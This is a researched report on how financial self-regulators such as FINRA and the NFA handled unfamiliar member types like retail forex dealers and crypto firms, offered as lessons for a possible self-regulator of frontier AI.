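# How self-regulatory organizations have adapted to unfamiliar member types, and what that implies for a frontier AI self-regulator

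## What a financial self-regulatory organization is and whom it was built to supervise

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry, under a government agency that approves the rules and can overturn the penalties. American securities and futures markets have worked this way for decades. An SRO is first designed to supervise a particular kind of firm, usually the kind that founded it. This report examines what happens when it must supervise another kind.

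The best-known SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities for the American public. In 2025 it oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The National Futures Association (NFA), operating since 1982, plays a similar role for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. It works under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). AI laboratories and lawmakers have rallied behind the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, so the record of how financial SROs coped with unfamiliar firms is now relevant to AI as well.

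### From draft to binding rule

Ideas for rules come from member firms, investors, the SEC and FINRA's own staff. As FINRA describes the process, staff develop a proposal, estimate its economic effects and take it to advisory committees, including one for small firms and one for large firms. The board of governors then votes either to publish the draft for comment, typically for one to two months, or to file it with the SEC directly. The SEC publishes the filing, generally takes comments for 21 days and asks FINRA to respond to them. It has up to 240 days from publication to approve or disapprove the proposal. Certain limited kinds of changes take effect on filing, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

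The merger that created FINRA went through the slower process for rule changes. In November 2006, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the SRO that had supervised most brokers since 1939, announced a plan with the owner of the New York Stock Exchange to combine their regulation of member firms. The NASD needed new by-laws, which count as a rule change. It filed them on March 19, 2007, and the SEC (2007) published them a week later. Seventy-two commenters sent 80 letters, the NASD replied in May and July, and the SEC approved the change on July 26.

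Four months is quick for a contested change, and Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, treats that speed as one of the model's main attractions because legislatures and courts cannot match it. But that comparison counts only the time after filing. FINRA's own two-month comment period, the SEC's full 240 days and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect add up to eleven months, not counting drafting, and a firm with a novel business can do a lot of trading in that time.

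### From examination to appeal

FINRA finds violations mainly through examinations and investigations. In 2025 its staff carried out 970 scheduled, risk-based examinations of member firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause.

In one case, FINRA alleged that Alpine Securities, a brokerage dealing in penny stocks (very cheap shares in small companies), had charged retail customers $5,000 a month per account and taken customers' securities without authority. A hearing panel decides such charges. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, the panel consists of a hearing officer on FINRA's staff, who chairs it, and two people from the industry, mostly current or former members of FINRA's committees. The panel consults published guidelines on penalties and writes a reasoned decision. Alpine's panel ruled in March 2022. According to Stradley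 Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority*, the panel found that the firm had charged unreasonable fees and misappropriated client assets, expelled it, and ordered it to stop the conduct and pay restitution. Mondaq's *FINRA Likely to Amend Expulsion Practices in Wake of DC Circuit Ruling* puts the customer harm that the panel cited at $54.5 million.

Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body. The appeal automatically suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. After the council, a member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The law firm Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), arguing against FINRA in another case, *Black v. FINRA*, traced one dispute through all of these stages. The 1938 law behind the NASD let the SEC uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty but never raise it, so SEC review, at least as Congress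 first designed it, protects the member more than the public. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine by a faster route, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

FINRA rarely expels or suspends firms. In 2025 it expelled one and suspended four, while it barred 187 individuals from the industry and suspended another 235. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution. It took 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). These totals don't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is scrutinizing them less.

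The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a 2004 review of the whole system, states that every broker must belong to an SRO. Expulsion is a serious threat even when it is rare, because a broker without a membership cannot lawfully do business with the public.

### Who pays and who governs

FINRA is funded mainly by its members and took in $1,663 million of operating revenue in 2025. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which rise with a member's trading, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for particular services such as exams and registrations, and 17% from work under contract, much of it for exchanges. FINRA keeps fines separate, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that the operating budget assumes no fines and that staff pay does not depend on them.

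This arrangement spares taxpayers the expense but makes the regulator financially dependent on the firms it disciplines. In 2004, the SEC worried that SROs were becoming dependent on a few large members and might go easy on them. One small exchange had drawn about 47% of its 2003 transaction charges from a single firm. FINRA, with 3,200 members, is less exposed to this risk than an SRO with a handful of members would be.

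FINRA's board has 22 seats. Ten belong to the industry, eleven to public governors, who may have no material business tie to a broker or an SRO, and one to the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting within their own size class. Firms with up to 150 registered people choose three, those with 151 to 499 choose one, and larger firms choose three. The 2007 by-laws reserved the other three industry seats for a trading firm on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a financial-planning firm or insurer's affiliate, and an affiliate of a fund company. The board's seats therefore matched the brokerage industry of 2007 fairly closely. A new sort of firm had no seat of its own and could join the board only by election within its size class or by appointment. FINRA has since appointed to the board the chief legal officer of Robinhood, a broker whose customers trade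 through a phone app.

### The shotgun behind the door

Before 1934, American law treated stock exchanges as private clubs whose rules were a contract among members, and courts rarely intervened. Richard Jennings (1964) writes in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* that the crash of 1929 and the congressional hearings after it made federal control inevitable and left open only how direct it would be. The first bill would have banned several trading practices outright. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, argued that a government trying to control the whole field directly would break down. His side largely won, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to register with the new SEC and discipline their own members, while giving the SEC reserve powers over their rules.

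The 1934 law left out brokers who traded "over the counter", meaning directly with one another and with customers instead of on an exchange. Their leaders wanted a self-regulator with legal standing and an antitrust exemption, and Congress provided for one in the Maloney Act of 1938. The NASD followed a year later. The 1938 terms were stricter than those for the exchanges, perhaps because the over-the-counter industry had asked for supervision while the exchanges had resisted it. The NASD had to file rule changes before they took effect, and the SEC could review its penalties. Neither condition then applied to the exchanges.

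William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC from 1937, wanted the exchanges to lead while government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", in the hope of never using it. But the SEC soon stepped in, imposing its own rules on short selling (the sale of borrowed shares) in January 1938 after the exchanges' rules had failed. Part of the trouble was that professional floor traders dominated the New York exchange's governing board and blocked reforms that would have cut into their profits, while the brokers who served the public had little voice. Even among its founding members, an SRO could suit one kind of business much better than another.

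For a generation afterwards, the SEC rarely used its power over the exchanges. Jennings, writing in 1964, counted one occasion on which it had overridden an exchange's rule, and called the agency "a rather tame watchdog". By then self-regulation at the American Stock Exchange had broken down completely, and an official study had found that SROs naturally tend to protect their members. Congress responded with amendments in 1975. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, these let the SEC initiate SRO rules as well as approve them, gave it a larger part in discipline, and required SROs to put outsiders on their boards. The Cato essay describes the long-run result as federalization, in which the private body still does the daily work but the agency increasingly decides the content of the rules.

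The 1975 reform also changed what membership meant. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Summary of Principal Provisions of Securities Acts Amendments of 1975* (1975), a member is someone who has agreed to be regulated, and an SRO must admit any applicant who meets its requirements. Founding members therefore cannot keep a firm out merely because its business is unfamiliar to them, and the SRO must enforce its rules on that firm even if no one wrote them with such a business in mind.

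The reverse problem, firms that never joined, is older. NASD membership was voluntary at first, but a rule barred members from giving non-members better terms than the general public got. Any broker who needed to trade with other brokers therefore had to join, and by the end of 1962, 83% of registered firms belonged to the NASD. Many of the rest sold mutual funds or shares in real-estate syndicates directly to households and didn't need other brokers, so the rule gave them no reason to join. Congress closed the gap in 1983 by making membership compulsory.

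### The firm the rules assume

According to the SEC's 2004 review, SRO rules cover a member's financial condition, operations, sales practices and staff qualifications. These rules fit a typical securities broker. It holds customers' money and securities, which it could steal or lose, so there are rules against misappropriation, such as those applied to Alpine. Its salespeople can mislead or overcharge customers, so they must pass exams and register. (FINRA administered more than 322,000 exams in 2025, some of them for other regulators.) The firm can also fail while holding customers' assets, so it must hold net capital, meaning liquid funds of its own to absorb losses. The NFA's founding members were similar, since futures brokers also hold customers' deposits, employ salespeople and can fail.

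Each of these rules has a regulatory hook, an activity that triggers it, such as holding a customer's money or recommending a trade. Without that activity, the rule doesn't apply, however much harm the firm can do in other ways.

FINRA's penalties also suit the kind of firm it was built to supervise. Restitution works because the typical loss is money that can be repaid. Individuals typically commit the wrongs, so barring them works too, which is presumably why FINRA barred 187 people and expelled one firm in 2025. Nearly all of these penalties come after the harm, which is usually soon enough when the offender is a dishonest salesman.

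### Four ways to handle a newcomer

When a firm arrives whose business the rules did not foresee, an SRO has broadly four responses, and it can combine them.

1. It can apply its existing rules unchanged. This needs no vote and no filing, and it works wherever the old hooks are present: a firm that takes custody of customers' assets can misappropriate them whatever the assets are. The danger is a firm that meets every rule and is still hazardous.

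2. It can reinterpret a rule, announcing for instance that "recommending" a trade includes some practice its drafters had never seen. Guidance of this kind can appear quickly. There is a limit, though, because an interpretation that goes beyond what the rule fairly implies counts in law as a rule change and needs a filing with the SEC.

3. It can write special rules for the new business. These can aim at the actual risk, and they carry the SEC's authority once approved. They also take the better part of a year, and the newcomer's competitors sit on the committees that review the draft.

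4. It can create a separate membership class, with its own conditions of entry and perhaps its own fees or board seats. The 1938 law already let an association restrict membership by type of business if the SEC agreed. A new class will usually mean new by-laws, on which FINRA's existing members vote, so the newcomers' place depends partly on the consent of firms unlike them. Congress can go around the members altogether and charter another SRO, as it did in 1975 with the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes rules for dealers in the bonds of states and cities.

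## Retail currency dealers under the National Futures Association, 2000 to 2017

The NFA had been operating for almost twenty years when a new kind of firm began to join it, one that let members of the public bet on exchange rates, a business called retail forex (short for foreign exchange). These firms were registered as futures brokers, like the NFA's founding members, but many had never handled a futures trade and had registered only because a law of December 2000 let registered firms deal in currencies with the public. Most of the NFA's rules did not apply to what they did, and the NFA spent much of the next decade writing new ones.

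### How a currency dealer differs from a futures broker

A futures broker is the customer's agent. It sends the customer's order to an exchange, where buyers and sellers meet, and collects a commission whether the customer makes or loses money. A clearinghouse then takes on the risk that either side will fail to pay. The broker has to keep customers' money separate from its own, and if it goes bankrupt, its futures customers are repaid before its other creditors.

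A retail currency dealer takes the other side of its customers' trades. A customer who expects the euro to rise buys euros from the dealer and can get out only by selling them back to the same dealer, with the dealer setting both prices. If the dealer does not offset the trade elsewhere, it gains whatever the customer loses. The CFTC's *Regulation of Off-Exchange Retail Foreign Exchange Transactions and Intermediaries* (2010), which contains the final federal rules for these firms, calls this a "zero-sum game". It requires dealers to give customers a risk warning that includes the sentence "Your dealer may offer any prices it wishes".

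Some dealers avoid betting against their customers. They make the same trade as each customer with a bank or another large trading firm, and earn their income from the spread, the gap between their selling and buying prices. The industry calls this straight-through processing. Customers have little way of knowing which kind of dealer they are using.

Customers also trade with leverage, putting down a security deposit that is a small fraction of the position they take. At 100 to 1, a $1,000 deposit controls $100,000 of currency, so a 1% move doubles the deposit or wipes it out. When the CFTC (2010) first proposed its rules that January, dealers were offering leverage of between 25 to 1 and 400 to 1, and sometimes more.

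A currency dealer's solvency matters more to its customers than a futures broker's does. No clearinghouse guarantees the dealer's trades, and in a bankruptcy its customers have no priority over its other unsecured creditors. A futures broker that runs short of capital can move its customers' positions to another broker, because exchange-traded contracts are interchangeable. A currency dealer's contracts exist only between the dealer and its customers, so another dealer would have to agree to take over each one.

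### A gap in the law, half closed

When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, the Treasury Department did not want the new agency to interfere with currency trading between banks. Congress therefore added a clause, the Treasury Amendment, that exempted such trading from the law. The CFTC maintained that the clause protected only large institutions. Some courts agreed, but in 1996 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that it exempted all off-exchange currency trading, including trading by households. Daniel J. Roth, then the NFA's president, testified in 2005 that forex fraud grew rapidly after that ruling (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*).

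Congress responded with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which for the first time expressly allowed off-exchange currency trading with retail customers. The dealer had to already be a regulated firm of a listed type, such as a bank, an insurer, a securities broker or a registered futures broker. Congress assumed that someone already supervised these firms.

The law relied on the NFA to supervise futures brokers, but a new firm could register as a futures broker, join the NFA and then do nothing but forex. In mid-2003, Roth said that such firms were "not really otherwise regulated", because the NFA's rules covered exchange-traded futures and generally not off-exchange currency deals (ThinkAdvisor, 2003).

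The act also required only the dealer to be a regulated firm, so anyone could telephone households to sell the trades. Roth told the Senate in 2005 that hundreds of unregistered firms were doing this telemarketing, and that some of the salespeople had already lost the right to work in futures because of sales fraud. Another loophole let a futures broker's unregistered affiliates act as dealers if the broker kept certain records about them. Some "shell" brokers did no business and seemed to exist only so that an affiliate could sell forex unsupervised.

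The CFTC could sue for fraud, but Congress had given it no power to write rules for retail forex, so it published guidance instead. The NFA could write rules for any firm that had joined it. Between 2000 and 2008, the usual roles were therefore nearly reversed. The NFA made the rules for these dealers, and the CFTC could do little more than approve those rules and prosecute fraud.

### The rules of 2003

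The NFA says it extended its programs to retail forex in 2002, but Roth and the CFTC's chairman did not announce its first substantial rules until August 26, 2003. The rules took effect on December 1, almost three years after Congress had opened the market. In the meantime, the CFTC had filed 41 forex cases. *A Summary of Remarks by CFTC Chairman James E. Newsome* (Newsome, 2003) reports that the defendants had cheated about 3,400 investors, and that the courts and the agency had ordered nearly $74.4 million in restitution and repayment of profits, an average of roughly $22,000 per victim.

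A trade report, *Onus now on dealers to guard against currency derivatives scams*, describes three requirements for dealers. They had to collect a security deposit from each customer, which capped leverage. They had to hold net capital that rose with the value of customers' open positions, since the dealer owes its customers whatever they win. They also had to supervise their employees, agents and affiliates, including people who were not NFA members.

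The duty to supervise was the most inventive of these. It let the NFA, which could not discipline unregistered telemarketers, discipline the dealers that accepted their customers. The NASD had once used its members similarly, by barring them from giving good terms to outsiders. But the method covers only members' own dealings, and most of the CFTC's forex cases involved unregistered firms.

### The Zelener ruling

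The next setback for the system came from a small fraud. Michael Zelener ran a boiler room, an office that sells by high-pressure telephone calls, and took millions of dollars from more than 200 customers. He told people they could earn 120% a year at almost no risk, and kept saying so after he knew that nearly all his customers had lost money. His contracts promised delivery of the currency within two days, but the firm kept renewing them, so nobody ever took delivery.

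The CFTC sued in 2003, arguing that these were in effect futures contracts because customers held them to speculate and never meant to receive any currency. The trial court found fraud but ruled that the CFTC had no jurisdiction, and in 2004 the federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, agreed. Earlier courts had considered a contract's purpose, but the Seventh Circuit looked mainly at the written terms. These did not guarantee customers a right of offset, meaning the right to cancel a position by making the opposite trade, so the court held that the contracts were not futures.

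Any firm could now copy the wording. In October 2007, the CFTC's acting chairman warned that other courts were adopting the Seventh Circuit's reasoning (House Committee on Agriculture, *Hearing to Review Reauthorization of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2009), and another appeals court did so in 2008. At the committee's *Hearing to Review Implications of the CFTC v. Zelener Case* (2009), Stephen Obie, the CFTC's acting head of enforcement, said that the ruling and the decisions that followed it had set the agency's forex program back five years. The CFTC had cut its forex caseload because it could not justify spending scarce money on fights over jurisdiction. Zelener, whose customers had lost $2 million, pleaded guilty to criminal fraud five years after the CFTC lost its case against him.

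A dealer had to register, and so join the NFA, only if its contracts counted as futures. After 2004 a well-advised firm could sell much the same product and argue that it had never needed to join. Roth therefore wanted Congress to presume that any leveraged commodity contract with a retail customer was a future unless the customer had a commercial use for the commodity or the means to make or take delivery. He wanted the presumption to cover all commodities because, he told the Senate in 2005, boiler rooms had always preferred familiar goods such as gold, sugar and heating oil, and would return to them if the remedy covered only currencies.

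### Under 1% of the members

The dealers that did join also took up a disproportionate share of the NFA's enforcement and arbitration work. In 2003 the NFA had 14 active forex dealers, which held about $170 million of customers' money. By 2005 it had 31, which held more than $700 million. They made up less than 1% of its roughly 4,000 member firms but accounted for half of its emergency enforcement actions and more than a tenth of its arbitration cases. The problem had grown by September 2007, according to Roth's later testimony, reprinted in Elite E Services' *NFA gears up for forex consolidation* (2007). The dealers then held over $1 billion and were still under 1% of the membership, but they accounted for more than half of all NFA enforcement cases and more than 20% of customer arbitration complaints.

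The enforcement share alone would be weak evidence of worse conduct, because a regulator finds more violations where it looks harder. The arbitration figure is better evidence because customers bring those complaints themselves, but it probably still overstates the difference in conduct. Forex dealers dealt directly with inexperienced households, whereas the NFA's other members included fund operators and trading advisers, many of whom would have had few small customers to complain about them. That difference in customers probably doesn't fully explain an overrepresentation of more than twenty to one.

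In 2005 the NFA had about 235 staff and a budget of about $35 million, all of it from the futures industry. Firms that had never dealt in retail forex were presumably paying for much of the policing of those that did. The NFA did charge forex dealers on a separate scale, which it revised from February 2012. Finance Magnates' *NFA keeps choking the forex industry* (2011), a hostile trade-press article, reported the change as an aggressive rise in fees.

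### From $1 million to $20 million

Roth thought the problem firms were futures brokers in name only, and that most of them had very little capital. He pointed out that the law had long required more capital from dealers than from agents. In 1978 Congress had required $5 million of net worth from firms selling certain options, and in 1984 the CFTC had set a $2.5 million minimum for another kind of leveraged dealer. In September 2007 he asked Congress to require at least $20 million from forex dealers, so that they could meet their obligations and would have a substantial amount of their own money at stake.

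The NFA was already raising its minimum capital requirement, and that autumn, with the CFTC's approval, it increased the figure from $1 million to $5 million. Euromoney's *NFA raises capital requirements* estimated that many dealers would need about $10 million once the extra capital for leverage and volume was added, and expected many to fall short. After Congress set the $20 million figure in 2008, the NFA phased it in, requiring $10 million from October 31, 2008, $15 million from January 17, 2009 and $20 million from May 16, 2009, according to the notice reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *NFA Increases Required Capital for Forex Dealers* (2008). By comparison, the NFA had set the minimum for ordinary futures brokers at $500,000 in 2006, according to a CFTC notice.

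These were very large sums for the firms concerned. The 31 dealers of 2005 held an average of about $23 million of customers' money, so a $20 million minimum would have required a typical dealer to put up nearly as much as its customers had. Large dealers could spread that cost over many more accounts. Euromoney's *NFA regulation* expected every legitimate firm to applaud the step to $5 million, while Finance Magnates reported a suspicion that major brokers were behind the NFA's requirements because they wanted to push out smaller rivals. It named no one, and the enforcement record was sufficient reason for the NFA to impose the requirements. But both explanations could be true, since a capital minimum removes honest firms with little money as well as fraudsters with none.

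A minimum like this can reduce the number of dealers in several ways, some better for customers than others. A firm that fails may lose its customers' money. A firm that merges transfers its customers to a stronger owner, and one that gives up retail business can return their money. A firm that moves abroad may keep the same customers but put them beyond the NFA's reach. A fall in the number of dealers is therefore weak evidence by itself that the public is safer.

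Some firms also changed their registration to avoid the $20 million capital minimum, which applied only to dealers that faced retail customers directly. FX Markets describes firms that registered as ordinary futures brokers, with a $1 million minimum, and dealt with other brokers that served the retail customers. The retail customers' money still depended indirectly on a thinly capitalized firm. The NFA closed this route by requiring more than $20 million from any futures broker acting as counterparty in forex with supposedly sophisticated clients such as these intermediary brokers. According to Katten's *NFA Amends FCM Capital Requirements for Forex Transactions with ECPs* (2013), the change took effect on June 20, 2013. That was about four years after the $20 million minimum had come fully into force.

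### The 2008 act and the 2010 rules

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization* records that Congress dealt with Zelener in the 2008 farm bill, enacted over the president's veto on May 22 of that year. The act gave the CFTC authority over leveraged currency contracts with retail customers, whether or not the contracts were futures, with exceptions for real deliveries and for firms that other agencies supervised. Congress thus changed the regulatory hook from a legal category that a contract's drafter could avoid to the combination of leverage, a retail customer and no actual delivery, which is much harder to draft around without giving up the business.

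The act also created a registration category for these firms, the retail foreign exchange dealer, and required them to join the NFA. It required the people who solicited customers to register and join the NFA too. It gave the CFTC the rulemaking power it had lacked since 2000.

By June 2009 the CFTC had opened 84 forex investigations and filed nine court cases, alleging that the defendants had misappropriated more than $134 million. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearing to Review Implementation of Changes to the Commodity Exchange Act* (2010) reports that 16 of the agency's 50 enforcement cases in fiscal year 2009 concerned fraud against retail forex customers.

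Roth's prediction about other commodities came true within about a year. Since the farm bill, the CFTC had received more than 50 complaints about possible boiler-room fraud outside currencies, and the NFA had found around 30 firms with suspicious offers in metals and energy. One man had lost over $600,000, nearly all his savings. Some of the sellers were people the NFA had expelled, and seven were registered forex dealers that had added the new products. A lawyer for Monex, a large precious-metals dealer, told the same 2009 hearing that state law was the better remedy, citing a model code in force in 22 states. Roth replied in effect that powers to punish fraud come too late. Registration, capital requirements, disclosure and audits are meant to prevent fraud, and a firm outside the NFA faces none of them.

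The CFTC's own rules took effect on October 18, 2010, almost ten years after the act that had opened the market. They drew on the agency's futures regulations and on the rules that the NFA had been applying to its forex members. Several important provisions began at the NFA:

- Dealers had to hold liquid assets at least equal to what they owed their retail customers. The NFA had introduced its version because it had found it so difficult to recover any money for customers after dealers failed or committed fraud. Restitution, the penalty that suits an ordinary broker, did not work when there was nothing left to return.
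- Beyond the $20 million minimum, dealers had to hold 5% of whatever they owed retail customers above $10 million. A dealer that owed $110 million would need $25 million.
- The CFTC set a floor for security deposits and left the NFA to fix the actual levels, decide which currencies counted as major and review both at least once a year.

Some of the CFTC's rules went further than the NFA's. The NFA had exempted dealers from the additional capital if they passed every trade on to another firm, reasoning that such dealers take little market risk. The CFTC refused the exemption because passing a trade on does not reduce what the dealer owes its customer. It also required each dealer to appoint a chief compliance officer, keep records of complaints and publish, for each of the last four quarters, the percentage of customer accounts that had made a profit. Dealers objected that no futures broker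 had to publish such a figure. The CFTC answered that futures brokers did not have the same conflict of interest.

The CFTC also gave way on a draft requirement that dealers be legally responsible for every firm that introduced customers to them. After complaints that this would put independent introducers out of business, it let those firms choose between a dealer's guarantee and holding their own capital.

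### The complaint about foreign competitors

The leverage limit caused the biggest fight. Since 2003 the NFA had required security deposits, which by early 2009 stood at 1% of the position for major currencies and 4% for others. Until February 2009 it exempted well-capitalized firms, some of which offered leverage of 200, 400 or even 700 to 1. In January 2010 the CFTC proposed a deposit of 10% for every currency, which would limit leverage to 10 to 1. FINRA had proposed a limit of 4 to 1 for some of its members' forex trades. With the same deposit, a customer might have been able to take a position in a major currency twenty-five times as large through an NFA member as through a FINRA member.

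The CFTC received more than 9,100 comments on its proposals, and a large majority of those on leverage opposed the 10% deposit. Dealers and traders argued that customers would move to firms abroad, which would take away American jobs and leave the customers with less protection or none. In March 2010, the chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the CFTC reported that many people shared this belief. The argument has some logic, since an account with a foreign website is easy to open, several foreign markets had no leverage limit, and the traders who want the most leverage have the most reason to look for it abroad.

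The CFTC doubted that most customers chose a dealer for its leverage, because those customers would already have moved to foreign markets with no leverage limit. When dealers made the same argument against the capital rules, the CFTC replied that Congress had just shown, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, that it wanted retail forex either regulated comprehensively or banned.

Neither reply settles the matter. Customers who had stayed while 100 to 1 was available at home might still have left at 10 to 1. Congress's wishes are a good reason to regulate, but they do not show where the customers went. Many of the comments on the other side were identical or nearly identical form letters, which are better evidence of how well the dealers organized their customers than of how many accounts would move. The CFTC settled on deposits of 2% for major currencies and 5% for the rest, allowing leverage of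 50 to 1 and 20 to 1. These figures were much closer to the NFA's than to the CFTC's own proposal, so the effect of a 10% deposit was never tested.

The offshore problem was real in a more limited sense. An SRO has authority only over its members, and national law determines who must be a member. The NFA could make the American business safer only up to the point at which customers preferred to trade offshore, where it had no authority.

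### A 20% move on a 2% deposit

Deposits and capital gave only limited protection against a sudden move. If a customer took a $100,000 position with the minimum 2% deposit, $2,000, and had nothing else in the account, a 20% move against the customer would cause a $20,000 loss, $18,000 more than the deposit.

Normally the dealer would have closed the position once the deposit was gone, but it cannot if the price jumps with no trading in between. The customer then owes the $18,000. The 2010 rules forbid guarantees against loss, so the dealer may not promise in advance to waive such debts. One firm had asked for permission to guarantee that customers could never lose more than their balance, arguing that software could close positions automatically. The CFTC refused, partly because not every dealer could cope with extremely volatile markets.

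Many households will not have the $18,000 they owe, and the dealer's loss then depends on what it did with its side of the trade. If it kept the position, it has made $20,000 on paper and collected only $2,000, but it is no poorer than before. If it copied the trade with a bank, it owes the bank $20,000 and has $2,000 from the customer, so it must pay the other $18,000 from its own capital. The same happens if it matched this customer with another who bet the opposite way and is now owed $20,000. Straight-through processing, which removes the dealer's conflict of interest, therefore leaves it more exposed to this kind of shock.

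The table repeats the calculation for the deposit levels that regulators used or proposed. The last column shows how many such customers would use up a dealer's $20 million minimum capital if it had copied every trade and none of the customers paid.

| Deposit | Customer puts in | Loss beyond the deposit | Customers needed to exhaust $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (NFA, 2009) | $1,000 | $19,000 | about 1,050 |
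| 2% (CFTC rule, 2010) | $2,000 | $18,000 | about 1,110 |
| 10% (CFTC proposal) | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% (FINRA proposal) | $25,000 | none | not applicable |

Doubling the deposit from 1% to 2% barely changes the result. A 2% deposit covers an ordinary day's price movements, but only a deposit near FINRA's figure would have covered a jump this large.

In January 2015, the Swiss National Bank abruptly stopped holding the euro above a minimum price in francs. The resulting jump caused severe losses at several retail brokers, according to FX Markets' *US regulator renews call for exchange trading*. The NFA could raise the required deposits on volatile currencies. Katten's *NFA Increases Minimum Security Deposits* describes how it temporarily raised the deposit on the Russian ruble to 20%. A deposit of that size would have absorbed exactly the loss in the example. But the NFA has to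 see the danger coming to use this tool, and a currency looks safe while a central bank is holding it steady.

Roth responded by telling FX Markets that moving retail forex onto exchanges would be positive, and that currencies were the only asset class that retail investors could trade away from exchanges. The move would have made the new dealers similar to the brokers the NFA regulated in 1982, with a clearinghouse to absorb the risk of default. The NFA made more modest changes in 2015. FindKnowDo's *NFA Increases Capital Requirements for Forex Dealers, Imposes New Risk Management Requirements* reports that the NFA kept the $20 million minimum and the 5% addition, required further capital for trades with larger clients and tightened its rules on how dealers manage risk.

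### Conflicts of interest and FXCM

Capital rules do not address the other hazard of the business, which is that dealers have a financial interest in their customers' losses. For example, a dealer can exploit the delay between an order and its execution without the customer noticing. Suppose a customer orders 100,000 euros at $1.1000 each. If the market rises to $1.1005 before the dealer fills the order, the dealer can quote the new price, and the customer pays $50 more. If the market falls to $1.0995, the dealer can fill the order at the old price and keep the $50 difference.

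The 2010 rules tried to limit this by requiring a dealer that changed its quote to move its buying and selling prices together, so that the spread did not widen. One commenter wanted the CFTC to say explicitly that a dealer that re-quotes must do so whichever way the market has moved. The CFTC replied that its intent was already clear, but its explanation addressed the width of the spread, which was not quite the commenter's concern. It otherwise relied on a duty to set prices fairly and to keep records of the method used, including any algorithm.

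The NFA also tried to involve the dealers in its governance by setting up an advisory committee of forex dealers, among them the chief executives of FXCM and Gain Capital and the chief operating officer of Global Futures and Forex. FX Markets' *US retail brokers dubious over NFA FX committee* reported that members doubted it would achieve much. Such a committee gives an SRO knowledge that its staff may lack, and gives the largest newcomers an early say in rules that will bind them and their smaller competitors.

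In 2017 the NFA removed FXCM from membership because the firm had not disclosed its interest in its main trading counterparty. Customers expect a dealer that passes on their trades to have no stake in the result, but a hidden interest in the firm on the other side gives it one. The NFA could check a dealer's capital from its regular financial reports, but to find a conflict like this one, it had to work out who was behind the company that took the trades.

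## Crypto firms in the United States, 2018 to 2026

The currency dealers joined the NFA, which then had to work out how to handle them, but most American crypto firms never joined an SRO. Many did not have to, and for several years FINRA left most of those that applied waiting.

A crypto token, such as bitcoin, is an entry on a blockchain, a record of ownership that many computers keep jointly and no single company controls. By 2018 Americans could buy many tokens on trading websites that usually matched buyers with sellers, acted as brokers and held customers' tokens. FINRA had long supervised firms that hold other people's assets, but its rules fit crypto poorly because lawyers could not agree whether a token was a security, and because a firm holding tokens could not easily prove that it controlled them.

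### Whether a token is a security

A firm has to join FINRA if it deals in securities for the public, but not if it only sells gold coins. Securities include shares and bonds, but also "investment contracts", which the Supreme Court defined in 1946 in a case about plots in a Florida orange grove. Under that definition, buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work.

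That definition fits some tokens well. A start-up that sells tokens to pay for software it has not yet written, and hints that their price will rise when the software is finished, is doing much the same thing as the grove's owners. Bitcoin has no such company behind it. Many tokens fall somewhere in between, and one that began as an investment contract may look less like one once no single person or company runs the software.

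The SEC's own view of crypto assets has changed. In March 2023 it wrote that its existing custody rule for investment advisers probably covered most of them, as funds or as securities. In February 2025 Commissioner Hester Peirce gave her opinion that most of the tokens then in commerce were probably not securities. Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) cited both statements in a speech on custody. Congress had not changed the definition of a security between the two statements, but the SEC's leadership had changed.

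Doubt about which tokens were securities was unusually awkward for FINRA because the answer decided whether a firm belonged in FINRA at all. Currency dealers had been able to avoid the NFA by rewording their contracts, until Congress changed the legal basis for its jurisdiction. FINRA could not settle the crypto question with its own rule because Congress, the SEC and the courts define what a security is, and they were deciding more or less one token at a time.

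Mondaq's *Not So Special After All* lists three further uncertainties: whether a broker could meet the legal standard for holding tokens that were securities, whether a public blockchain could count as an approved place to keep them, and whether the rule protecting customers' assets covered tokens that were not securities.

### Proving control of a secret number

The SEC's 1972 Customer Protection Rule requires a broker to keep possession or control of the securities its customers have paid for, separate from its own. This is easy to check for ordinary shares because they are usually recorded at a central depository, which an examiner or auditor can ask to confirm the broker's holdings. The system can also cancel a mistaken transfer.

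Anyone who knows a token's private key, a long secret number, can move the token. A thief can copy the key and leave the original in place. A broker can prove that it has the key by making a small transfer, but no such test can prove that nobody else has a copy.

SEC and FINRA staff set out this problem in their *Joint Staff Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody of Digital Asset Securities* on July 8, 2019. They added that a broker holding the key might still be unable to reverse a mistaken or fraudulent transfer, and that its auditors might struggle to confirm that the tokens in its accounts existed. They also cited an estimate that thieves had taken about $1.7 billion of bitcoin and other tokens in 2018, 3.6 times the previous year's total, including about $950 million taken in cyberattacks on trading platforms.

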